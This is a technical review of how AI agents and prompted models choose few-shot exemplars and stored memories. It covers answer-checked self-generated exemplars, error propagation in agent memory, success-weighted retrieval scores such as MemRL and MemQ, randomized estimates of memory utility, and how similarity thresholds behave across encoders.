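*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) describes another remedy besides variety, a method called ECHO that has the model rewrite its exemplars' solutions to follow a more uniform pattern. With ECHO, accuracy improved when the exemplars came from the query's own cluster.

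An answer key would have removed the wrong potato solutions, but it would not have shown whether the reasoning supported the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the match between question, reasoning and answer matters by shuffling each part in the hand-written MultiArith exemplars. Accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 73.8 percent when they shuffled the questions, 43.8 percent for the reasoning and 17.0 percent for the answers. Newer models may depend less on this match, since Chung and colleagues found almost no loss when they gave 16 exemplars the same reasoning.

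### Medprompt's answer check

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, also let a model write its own exemplars and retrieved them by similarity, but they had an answer key. Their method, Medprompt, used GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions:

1. GPT-4 writes reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set.
2. If the answer matches the key, the system stores the question, its embedding, the reasoning and the answer. If not, it discards the question.
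3. For a new question, the system retrieves the five stored questions with the highest cosine similarity.
4. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 81.4 percent for GPT-4 with five ordinary examples. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and few-shot prompting and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. These figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. They did not test Medprompt with the rejected solutions left in, so the contribution of the answer check is unknown.

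Nori and colleagues acknowledge that wrong reasoning can still reach the right answer. With four options, a guess is right one time in four. They also describe generating several solutions per training question, with the options shuffled, and keeping those that reach the correct answer. With five guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 76 percent (1 − 0.75⁵). GPT-4 did much better than guessing, so the share of bad reasoning was probably far lower than these figures suggest, but it may have been higher among the hardest questions.

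With five fixed exemplars and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9 percent using reasoning it had written itself and 83.8 percent using reasoning written by clinicians. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's longer, more detailed explanations may have suited the model better. Self-written exemplars with checked answers are therefore a serious alternative to expert ones, at least for a model that is already good at the task.

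The answer key probably helps explain why retrieval worked for Medprompt and failed on MultiArith, but GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than GPT-3 and would have made fewer mistakes to pass on.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

An agent that stores its runs creates a feedback loop, because today's output can become tomorrow's exemplar. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

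- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. It started with 100 stored runs, retrieved four per task and worked through 2,392 tasks.
- AgentDriver predicts the path that a self-driving car should take. It started with 180 stored cases, retrieved one at a time and worked through 2,000 tasks.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. It started with 100 cases, retrieved three at a time and worked through 1,200 tasks.

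The researchers compared four rules for adding new runs to memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed successfully.

| Runs added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pool) | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Runs that matched the ground truth | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

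Storing every example did worse than storing nothing new, and checking examples against the ground truth before storing them did best. The CIC-IoT agent's results hardly changed. In practice, a person would have to do the ground-truth check, but the researchers used the known answers instead. The best result therefore shows what an agent could gain from reliable feedback on every task, which few deployed agents receive.

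For EHRAgent, the model check was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. It let in about 1,780 runs, but at 31.35 percent accuracy only about 750 runs in total were correct, so more than half of those let in must have been wrong. Accuracy was still more than twice as high as when the agent stored everything. Perhaps the runs that never finished were the most harmful examples.

When AgentDriver used a separate model as a judge, its success rate ended up below that of the fixed pool. The judge approved 981 runs and the success rate was 37 percent, compared with 998 runs and 51 percent for the ground-truth check. The two checks added almost the same number of records, so the difference came from which runs the agent stored.

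Even the strict checks were somewhat lenient. For EHRAgent, a run passed if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its output. For AgentDriver, a path passed if its average distance from the recorded one was below a limit, so the memory could fill up with paths that were only roughly right.

### Following past runs, mistakes included

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following, the agent's tendency to produce output similar to the retrieved output when the retrieved task closely resembles the new one. They measured output similarity differently for each agent. For EHRAgent, they used a tool that detects copied code. In AgentDriver, the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

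Similar tasks often have similar correct outputs, so this correlation does not prove that the agents were copying. The researchers also plotted running averages, which can rise together simply because a growing memory contains closer matches.

In another experiment with AgentDriver, the agent received the same retrieved cases as before, but with the recorded human path instead of the agent's predicted one. Performance improved at once, so errors in the stored paths had been lowering it. The gap in performance between recorded and predicted paths grew over time when the agent stored every run or relied on the model judge, which the researchers call error propagation. With the strict check, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own paths worked better than the recorded ones. Adding random errors to the starting memory also caused performance to drop rapidly within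 500 tasks, even when the agent stored nothing new.

### Correct records that do not help

A run can pass the strict check and still make a poor exemplar. Xiong and colleagues found records whose tasks looked similar to new ones but whose outputs differed from what the agent then produced, which they call misaligned experience replay. These records resemble near-miss exemplars, but the researchers identified them by comparing outputs and did not examine whether each task needed a different method.

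To remove them, the agent kept track of how well tasks went after it had retrieved each record. It deleted record i if both of these conditions held:

- number of retrievals of i > n
- average score on the tasks that used i ≤ β

For EHRAgent with strict checks, n was 5 and β was 0.7. A record used for ten tasks, six of them successful, would average 0.6, which is below β, so the agent would delete it. This average is a simple version of the usefulness scores that systems such as MemRL learn.

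Combined with strict checks, this deletion rule raised success from 38.9 to 42.7 percent for EHRAgent, from 50.9 to 51.8 percent for AgentDriver and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent for the CIC-IoT agent. Every run the agents added to memory had passed the check, so at least part of the gain probably came from removing correct records that did not help.

However, the average score leaves out how the agent would have done without the record, and is therefore not the same as utility. EHRAgent succeeded on only about 40 percent of its tasks, so a record with a 60 percent success rate may have been helping, but the rule would delete it. A record that the agent retrieved mainly for hard tasks would also look worse than it was.

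The rule also depends on a reliable check. When the model judge supplied the scores, deletion lowered the CIC-IoT agent's success from 60.7 to 53.1 percent and AgentDriver's from 37.0 to 34.0 percent.

Another rule deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved recently. With strict checks, this rule reduced EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Using both rules left 248 records, and accuracy was 42.9 percent, so three-quarters of the verified memory had been unnecessary or harmful.

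### Errors that return through rules

Many agents also store rules that a model has derived from earlier runs. A rule is shorter than a full run and easier to apply to a new task, but it may leave out the conditions under which it worked. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a bad rule could survive its own deletion:

1. The agent derives a faulty rule from earlier runs and stores it.
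2. It follows the rule on a new task and stores that run too.
3. Someone deletes the rule, but the run remains.
4. The agent derives a new rule from that run and repeats the error.

The experiments tested memory designs on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

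| What the agent kept | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Runs | 53.5 |
| Rules | 49.0 |
| Runs and rules | 49.3 |
| Runs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9 |

Stored runs did better than stored rules in seven of the nine combinations, and in the two exceptions the difference was about a point or less. On average, every kind of memory beat having none, so the paper's title overstates the problem. The title does fit the result for Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, where keeping both runs and rules gave 7.2 percent, compared with 9.4 percent with no memory.

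In the best design, which the researchers call Anti-Persistence, the agent stores its past runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it either uses similar runs directly or has the model derive guidance from them, which it then discards after the task. Another test compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded (%) | Stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
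| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

This is good evidence that storing derived rules can hurt, especially with a weaker model, but it does not show that the errors returned by the route described above. To test this, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules were in use during the runs that produced each new rule. They flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they had a flagged ancestor. But some rules may have been flagged only because the agent retrieved them for harder tasks, and the researchers say that the pattern does not establish a cause.

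Screening the rules gave mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen each new rule raised the rules-only agent's success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding a fixed set of screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Rules approved by a strong model could therefore still reduce performance when the agent already had guidance made for the task. Neither comparison has error estimates, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

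### Reliability and relevance

Verification tests whether an exemplar is reliable, meaning that it solves its own problem correctly, but not whether it is relevant to the next problem. Qiu and colleagues' altered film reviews were reliable in this sense but still lowered accuracy.

He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, separate the two in a pilot study of exemplars made from questions without known answers. The model solves each question several times, and the system measures how much the answers disagree:

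H = −(1 / log K) × Σ p log p

K is the number of attempts, and p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. With three attempts, H is 0 if all agree, about 0.58 if two agree and 1 if all differ. The system keeps a solution only if H is below a set limit. This filters out inconsistent answers, but a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets an H of 0.

He and colleagues used the true answers afterwards to see how well the filter had worked. The last two columns give accuracy on the test questions.

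| Dataset | Test questions | Stored answers that were right (%) | No exemplars (%) | Stored exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 50 | 97.1 | 88 | 86 |
| SVAMP | 100 | 96.3 | 90 | 92 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 91.4 | 89 | 90 |
| MultiArith | 100 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |

On AQuA, 34 of the 35 stored answers were right, but accuracy still fell by one question. The researchers take this as a sign that the exemplars were reliable but not relevant, though a drop that small could easily be chance. The filter checked only the answers, so some of the stored reasoning may have been wrong.

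Their argument for treating the problems separately does not depend on that result. They show that

P(error) ≤ P(error | all exemplars reliable and relevant) + P(some unreliable) + P(some irrelevant)

Suppose the three terms on the right are 5, 10 and 30 percent. The error rate is then at most 45 percent. Perfect checking removes the 10 percent term and lowers the limit to 35 percent, but it doesn't change the 30 percent term. The actual error rate could be much lower, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

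Retrieval is supposed to reduce the last term. In the pilot, the researchers compared choosing examples by word overlap with choosing them at random on three datasets, and accuracy was the same on all three. They used at most 100 questions from each dataset, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. They did not try embeddings.

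## How can past success be combined with similarity in one score?

The usual method keeps a running success score for every stored exemplar and ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of that score and their similarity to the query. In tests with agents, this combined score has generally beaten similarity alone, but by much less on new tasks than on tasks the agent has already attempted. An exemplar's success score also rises when the agent succeeds with it in the prompt, whether or not the exemplar helped, and no choice of weights can correct this.

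### How MemRL ranks its memories

MemRL, the agent memory system described earlier, stores three things for each past task: an embedding of the request, a summary of what the agent did, and a number Q that estimates how well tasks go when this memory is in the prompt. Its designers, Zhang and colleagues, keep failed attempts as well as successful ones. The agent handles a new task as follows:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the new request and each stored one, drops every memory that does not exceed the threshold, and keeps at most k₁ of the rest, starting with the most similar. If nothing passes, it works without any memory.
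2. It standardises the candidates' similarities and Q values. For each quantity, it subtracts the candidates' mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that both have a mean of 0 and the same spread.
3. It scores each candidate and puts the k₂ highest in the prompt:

   score = (1 − λ) × standardised similarity + λ × standardised Q

4. After the task, it updates every memory it used, where r is the reward and α sets the speed of learning:

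   new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

5. It stores the new attempt as another memory, with a Q of 0.

The ranking depends only on similarity when λ = 0 and only on Q when λ = 1. The main experiments used λ = 0.5 and α = 0.3.

Suppose three memories pass a threshold of 0.6.

| Memory | Similarity | Q | Standardised similarity | Standardised Q | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.22 | −1.02 | 0.10 |
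| B | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.4 | −1.22 | −0.34 | −0.78 |

B comes first. At λ = 0, A would win, and B overtakes it once λ passes about 0.34.

A fourth memory, D, has the highest Q, 0.95, but the threshold excludes it because its similarity is only 0.45. Without the threshold, D would rank third at λ = 0.5, ahead of C, and first at λ = 1, even though its Q comes from a different kind of task.

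Standardising matters because the two quantities have different ranges. Here the similarities span 0.2 and the Q values span 0.7. A raw average would give A and C the same score, 0.55, although A is much closer to the query. But standardising can inflate trivial differences. Similarities of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 would produce the same standardised values as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

If the agent uses B and fails, with α = 0.1 and a reward of 0 for failure, B's Q falls from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.81. (If failure counts as −1, which MemRL's theory allows, it falls to 0.71.) With α = 0.3 and a reward of 0, it falls to 0.63. Even with this larger α, B would still rank first after three failures in a row, provided the Q values of A and C did not change, and would fall behind A after the fourth.

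A high α makes Q adapt quickly but also makes it noisy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the variance of Q is at most α / (2 − α) times the variance of the reward. If the agent succeeds half the time with a memory, the reward has a variance of 0.25, so with α = 0.3 the standard deviation of Q can be as large as 0.21. Two equally good memories could easily have Q values of 0.3 and 0.7.

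### Repeated tasks and new tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran each agent through the same tasks ten times while its memory grew. They also tested the agent on new tasks with its memory frozen. BigCodeBench tasks require programs that use a wide range of software libraries, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields. One rival system, MemP, stores step-by-step procedures from past runs but does not learn a success score. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. For the repeated tasks, they come from the last of the ten passes.

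| Test and model | No memory | Similarity only | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, repeated (GPT-4o) | 48.5 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| BigCodeBench, new (GPT-4o) | 48.5 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Operating system, repeated (GPT-4o-mini) | 67.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| Operating system, new (GPT-4o-mini) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Database, repeated (GPT-4o-mini) | 86.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
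| Database, new (GPT-4o-mini) | 84.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| ALFWorld, repeated (GPT-5-mini) | 77.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
| ALFWorld, new (GPT-5-mini) | 83.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| HLE, repeated (Gemini 3 Pro) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 52.2 | 57.0 |

On BigCodeBench, retrieving by similarity alone did slightly worse than having no memory, while MemRL gained 11 points on repeated tasks. Most of that gain cannot come from the success score, because MemP, which doesn't use one, came within two points of MemRL. On new BigCodeBench tasks, MemRL's lead over no memory shrank to 2.3 points.

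Repetition helps a lot because the agent can retrieve its own earlier attempts at the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the agent learn only from those attempts. With this restriction, the agent solved 61.0 percent of HLE questions at least once in ten passes, compared with 60.6 percent for full MemRL, so memories of other questions added nothing. They describe the HLE gain as memorisation. On the operating-system tasks, which resemble one another much more, the same restriction lowered the score by 9 points.

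### What the ablations isolate

Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0 to 1, and 0.5 worked best. Performance levelled off early with similarity alone and became erratic with Q alone. They report these results as curves from one setting, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting point but may not be the best value in other settings.

The same paper also compared three retrieval sizes on HLE's computer science and AI questions. Using three memories from five candidates worked better than using one from three or five from ten. Both numbers changed each time, so the test can't show whether the number of candidates or the number of memories in the prompt made the difference. *Self-Guided Function Calling in Large Language Models via Stepwise Experience Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different combined score, which ranks past tool-using runs by their similarity to the query, their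 overlap in the tools required and whether the user's intent matches. Accuracy peaked at 67.9 percent with four exemplars and then declined.

There is little evidence for the threshold itself. On HLE, Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting, defined as the share of an epoch's failures that were on tasks the agent had solved before. MemRL averaged 0.041 and MemP 0.051. When they removed both the standardisation and the threshold from MemRL, forgetting rose to 0.073. They did not test removing the threshold alone, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from removing it.

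Another experiment suggests that the threshold helps when a pool mixes very different tasks. The researchers merged the operating-system and database memories into a single pool. Success stayed at 96.0 percent on database tasks and fell from 78.8 to 78.4 percent on operating-system tasks. They credit the threshold with keeping the two kinds apart. Ranking by similarity might have had much the same effect, though, since MemRL shortlists only the ten most similar memories.

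### Credit for memories that led to other memories

MemRL updates only the memories in the current prompt. If an agent uses memory P to solve one task, stores that solution as memory M, and later uses M to solve another task, P gets no credit for the later success. MemQ, by Liao and colleagues, passes some of the credit back to P. Whenever the agent stores a new memory, MemQ records the memories in the prompt at the time as the new memory's parents.

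For a retrieved memory m, a reward R and a newly stored memory n, the update starts from an error term:

error = R + γ × Q(n) − Q(m)

The discount γ gives m some credit for the expected value of the new memory. MemQ adds α times the error to the retrieved memory's Q. It also adds a smaller amount to the Q of each ancestor, and this amount shrinks by a fixed factor with each generation.

On AutomationBench, a test of office-style workflows, MemQ used an α of 0.3, a γ of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4 per generation. Suppose the agent retrieves only M, whose Q is 0.5, and succeeds. The new memory starts with the average Q of its parents, so its Q is also 0.5. The error is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, so M gains 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and P gains 0.4 times as much, or 0.09. MemQ then averages the changes from each pass and caps them. Because Q now includes future value, it no longer estimates a success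 rate.

For retrieval, MemQ rescales Q to between 0 and 1 and computes a weighted sum of Q and the raw similarity. Before this step, it applies the "radius of competence" threshold described earlier, but the threshold was set to zero on AutomationBench and DSBench, a data-science test, so it had little effect there.

Liao and colleagues compared MemQ with MemRL and other systems on five tests of agents and programming. The averages below are percentages of tasks solved.

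| Memory | New tasks | Repeated tasks, last pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Similarity only | 51.4 | 57.1 |
| MemP | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| MemRL | 53.2 | 67.3 |
| MemQ | 56.2 | 71.5 |

MemRL did clearly better than MemP on repeated tasks but slightly worse on new ones. This result is less favourable to MemRL's success score than the one in the original MemRL paper, and it comes from a group that includes several of MemRL's designers.

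MemQ led on all five tests. When credit could not reach earlier generations, its score on new tasks fell by 8.6 points on LiveCodeBench (programming), 4.4 on BFCL (calling software functions) and 4.9 on DSBench. The LiveCodeBench test has only 35 problems, so a drop of 8.6 points is three problems.

Different starting values weaken the comparison between MemQ and MemRL on DSBench and AutomationBench, where MemQ had its largest leads over the best rival. MemRL's new memories started with a Q of 0, while MemQ's inherited their parents' average, or 0.66 if they had no parents. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, MemQ scored 51.4 percent on new problems with inherited values and 34.3 percent when every new memory started at 0. Some of its lead over MemRL may therefore come from better starting values rather than from passing credit back.

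The paper also includes the most detailed published test of the weights. These are percentages of tasks solved.

| Weight on similarity | Weight on Q | LiveCodeBench, repeated | LiveCodeBench, new | BFCL, repeated | BFCL, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.9 | 45.7 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 67.2 | 63.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 58.6 | 48.6 | 73.6 | 61.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 51.4 | 71.8 | 60.1 |
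| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 55.0 | 42.9 | 65.8 | 56.8 |

In every column, the best mixture of the two signals scores higher than either signal alone, which is fairly good evidence for combining them. The best weight is much less certain. On new BFCL tasks, the two highest scores are at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on similarity, with lower scores in between, which looks like noise.

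### Success with a memory is not success because of it

Zhang and colleagues show that Q approaches the average reward on the tasks for which the agent retrieves a memory. Utility, as defined earlier, also requires the result on the same tasks without that memory, and MemRL never measures this. Two invented memories illustrate the difference:

| Memory | Retrieved for | Success without it | Success with it | Q approaches | Utility |
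|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Easy tasks | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| F | Hard tasks | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | +0.3 |

E looks far better but does nothing, and a rule that deletes memories with poor average scores would remove F first.

MemRL's design probably reduces this problem. E and F compete only if both pass the similarity threshold for the same query, and memories that do so have probably been used on similar tasks of similar difficulty. Standardising Q within the shortlist then removes any advantage they share. But the tasks never overlap completely, and they overlap less if the threshold is low enough to admit many memories.

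Zhang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.86 between Q and task success as evidence that Q works. Tasks succeeded 21.5 percent of the time when Q was in its lowest range and 88.1 percent when it was in its highest. MemQ's values show a similar pattern. But differences in task difficulty could produce this correlation even if the memories had no effect, since easy tasks would both raise Q and succeed again later.

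*Honest Lying* (2026) describes a small experiment that separates the difficulty of a task from the harm done by an agent's notes. The agent, running on GPT-3.5-turbo, was stuck on 16 household tasks while using notes on its earlier failures. The researchers repeated the tasks and erased the notes before every attempt. The agent still failed 14 of them within ten attempts, so those tasks were too hard for it. It solved the other two on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with the notes. A success record would have counted against the notes in all 16 cases, including the 14 where the task was too hard.

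Luck also adds noise to scores based on past success. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined what agents did with their memories during each run. Of the 383 runs in which a memory helped, 89 failed, and 5 of the 16 runs in which a memory did harm succeeded. Of the 383 runs, 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory. With memory, 71 runs succeeded on tasks that had failed all four times without it, but a memory had visibly helped in only six of them. Rewarding every memory in the prompt would mostly have rewarded memories that had not contributed to the success.

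It is also hard to tell whether a memory caused a failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it, which should be the clearest cases of harm. A judge model traced 52 percent of these failures to a memory that the agent had followed, and in some of these cases the memory was valid but did not apply to the task. The judge found no link to memory in the other failures.

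Memories in the same prompt receive the same reward. If the agent always retrieves a useful memory together with a useless one, both receive the same updates, and their Q values converge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Shapley values, which average a memory's contribution over every combination of the others. Five memories have 32 combinations, so calculating the values exactly would require running each task many times.

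They also warn that if a checker passes a wrong output, every memory behind that output gains value.

### Choosing some memories at random

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, apply the idea behind randomized medical trials to retrieval. These trials assign patients to a treatment at random so that the healthier ones do not all end up in one group. The memories in the paper are mostly passages from long conversations that contain facts needed for later questions, so they are not exemplars in the strict sense, but the problem of assigning credit is the same.

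Randomising also helps an agent learn about memories it would otherwise never retrieve. Success records can't show whether those memories are useful. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, similarity search never retrieved 54 percent of the passages needed for an answer. On LoCoMo, a similar test, the figure was 67 percent. In MemRL, such a memory would keep its starting Q of 0 and look worthless, making the agent even less likely to try it.

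The method works as follows:

1. Fill most of the places in the prompt by similarity, but reserve a few for random draws. In one set-up, two of six places were random.
2. Draw from a fixed pool of memories and balance the draws so that each memory appears equally often. With 90 runs, two places and 32 memories, each appears five or six times. Independent draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five appearances.
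3. Estimate a memory's utility as the average result in runs where it was in the prompt minus the average in runs where it was not.

The runs that include the memory are chosen at random, so hard questions are no more likely to appear in runs with it than in runs without it. The other memories in the prompt also vary, so a useless memory isn't repeatedly credited with the effect of the same useful one.

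One question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, but the relevant passage ranked 23rd of 458 by similarity. Behnam and Wang first removed memories from the store at random. The retrieved passages were identical in all 90 runs, so the relevant passage's estimated utility was exactly zero. When they instead filled places in the prompt at random, six appearances of the passage were enough to estimate its utility at +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

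Another case shows how a correct and necessary memory can have negative utility. The task was to find the total number of hours a user had spent gaming, which was 140. A passage that mentioned 10 hours on one game had an estimated utility of −0.26, because the model tended to answer 10 when given the passage without the others.

Behnam and Wang used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated necessary memories from unnecessary ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen necessary memory scores higher than a randomly chosen unnecessary one, so 0.5 is chance. On LongMemEval, estimates made by removing memories from the store had an AUC of 0.54, and estimates made by randomly assigning places in the prompt had an AUC of 0.66. On LoCoMo, estimating utility separately for each question gave 0.78, but using a single score per memory across all questions gave 0.58.

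That last result is a problem for any system that stores one number per memory. When the researchers averaged a memory's utility over past questions, or took its maximum, no such summary had a correlation above 0.10 with the memory's contribution to new questions. They conclude that a system cannot use even a well-measured utility to decide which memories to delete.

The result may count less against MemRL, which ranks memories after seeing the query and can use similarity to adjust for it. Exemplars may also carry over better than facts, because a worked method can apply to many problems, while most of the necessary passages in LoCoMo mattered for only one question in about thirty.

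With the random places, average answer quality on 30 LongMemEval questions fell modestly, from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest losses were on questions where similarity search had already found the right passages. Choosing the pool for the random draws is a bigger obstacle. The researchers deliberately put the memories that mattered in the pool, and the practical selection rules they tested found almost none of those memories. The method is therefore a sound way to measure utility but not yet a complete memory system.

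In some tests, MemQ ignored its scores between 1 and 10 percent of the time and drew at random from the memories that had passed the threshold. This lets it try memories it rarely selects, but it feeds the results into the same Q values and does not compare runs with and without each memory.

Shuffling the records in memory is a cruder way to test whether their contents matter at all. In a study of robots, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that carefully prepared records raised task success from 39.1 to 74.3 percent, and that shuffling them lowered it to 38.6 percent. The improvement therefore came from having the right records, not just more text in the prompt, though shuffling doesn't give a score for any single record.

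### Measuring usefulness directly

In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured utility by repeatedly running the same tasks with different exemplars. Their model controls a simulated robot arm, and its exemplars are recorded demonstrations of tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. At every step, the system finds the four stored camera frames that look most like the current view and gives them to the model along with the actions taken.

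Each task had 20 demonstrations. The researchers drew 60 random sets of five and tested each set from the same ten starting positions, for 600 runs per task. Each demonstration appeared in about 15 sets. A regression estimated how much its presence raised or lowered success compared with the demonstrations it replaced. Because every set was tested from the same starting positions, no demonstration benefited from easier ones. Varying the sets let the regression separate the effects of demonstrations that were used together.

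They tested the resulting scores on 40 new starting positions for each of 19 tasks, or 760 runs per method.

| Five demonstrations chosen by | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest measured utility | 66.4 |
| Greatest similarity to the starting view | 55.7 |
| Random draw | 55.5 |
| Lowest measured utility | 43.8 |

Choosing demonstrations by utility scored almost 11 points higher than choosing them by similarity, which did no better than chance. In one task, the demonstration most similar to the starting view ranked 19th of 20 in measured utility.

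All of these demonstrations were of the right task, however. When the researchers swapped in demonstrations of a different task, success fell from 87.9 to 1.7 percent on tasks from the model's training and from 26.2 to 0.6 percent on others. In a pool that mixed two tasks with different-looking scenes, the five most similar demonstrations always came from the right task, but when the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, choosing by similarity did no better than chance. These results support MemRL's practice of filtering by similarity before ranking by usefulness, but they suggest that the filter can fail when different tasks look alike.

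Choosing demonstrations by utility helped more when the system chose fewer of them. On seven of the tasks, the advantage was 12.9 points with three demonstrations and 11.8 with five, but only 0.7 with ten. Ten is half of the pool of 20, so even the best set of that size contains many middling demonstrations. Dropping the five worst and drawing at random from the other 15 gave no clear improvement over drawing from all 20.

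Individual scores remained unreliable even after 600 runs. Li and colleagues calculated the scores separately from two halves of the starting positions, and the two resulting rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The scores were informative enough to pick a good group of five but not to identify the best demonstration. An agent that has used a memory only five or ten times, on tasks of varying difficulty, has much weaker evidence for that memory's Q value.

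Fitting the scores took about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor per task. A simpler method, which used a sixth of the runs, tried ten random sets ten times each and kept the best one. On the seven tasks, it reached 73.8 percent, compared with 65.7 for similarity and 77.5 for the full method, so it achieved about two-thirds of the full method's gain. Both methods need a task that the system can repeat safely and a reliable test of success. The study covers only one robot model. Three other versions of the model failed a preliminary check that they used their demonstrations at all, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison on them.

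## How is a similarity threshold set?

A developer has to set a similarity threshold by testing it with their own encoder, example pool and model, because the same value can be far too lenient in one system and far too strict in another. They can label pairs of texts by hand and find the similarity above which most pairs are relevant, but it is better to measure how the threshold changes the share of correct answers. The best-documented thresholds come from systems that retrieve stored facts, conversations or phrases, so the methods used to set them are more useful for choosing few-shot examples than the values themselves.

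### Why 0.7 has no fixed meaning

Some encoders give high similarity scores to unrelated texts. In *Taken by Surprise*, Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo (2023) compared English words using the encoder sentence-t5-base. "Dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.850 with "potato", 0.852 with "the" and 0.849 with "Alsatian", a breed of dog. The average similarity between "dog" and the 25,474 words in their dictionary was 0.785, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.7 would admit about 99.99 percent of the dictionary.

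Even a cutoff of 0.6 was extremely strict with another encoder, Qwen-3-8B-Embedding. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues found in *PersistBench* (2026) that, at this cutoff, assistants failed to make full use of helpful facts about a user in 97 percent of cases. The texts were sentences instead of single words, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

Scores can be high for every pair because all the embeddings share a component. Suppose two unrelated texts have embeddings m + u and m + v, where m is the shared part, u and v are specific to each text, and all three are at right angles to one another. If m has length 2 and u and v have length 1, the dot product is 4 and each embedding has length √5, so

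cos = 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

Without the shared part m, the cosine would be 0. Subtracting the average embedding from every vector removes much of m, but it also changes all the scores, so the developer has to set the cutoff again.

The right threshold depends on the kind of text, even with the same encoder. Sultan and Shahaf (2022), in *Life is a Circus and We are the Clowns*, built a program that finds analogies between processes, such as a cell and a factory. It matches mitochondria to electrical generators because both are answers to the question "what provides something?", so it has to detect when two verbs, or two such questions, mean nearly the same thing. They used one encoder for both but set the cutoff at 0.5 for verbs and 0.7 for questions. Most of the questions have only two to five words, and many share "what" and "something", which probably raises their similarity regardless of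 the verb.

Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam (2026), in *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI*, report a similar shift in scores within one system. CALMem, their memory system for AI assistants, retrieves passages from a user's past conversations. Relevant passages from earlier sessions scored 0.65 to 0.85, while those from the current session tended to score 0.75 to 0.90 because they shared more vocabulary and subject matter with the query.

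Collections of tasks also differ in how similar their tasks are to one another. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.186 among the HLE questions they used to test MemRL. A cutoff suited to closely related tasks would leave most HLE questions with no memories except earlier attempts at the same question.

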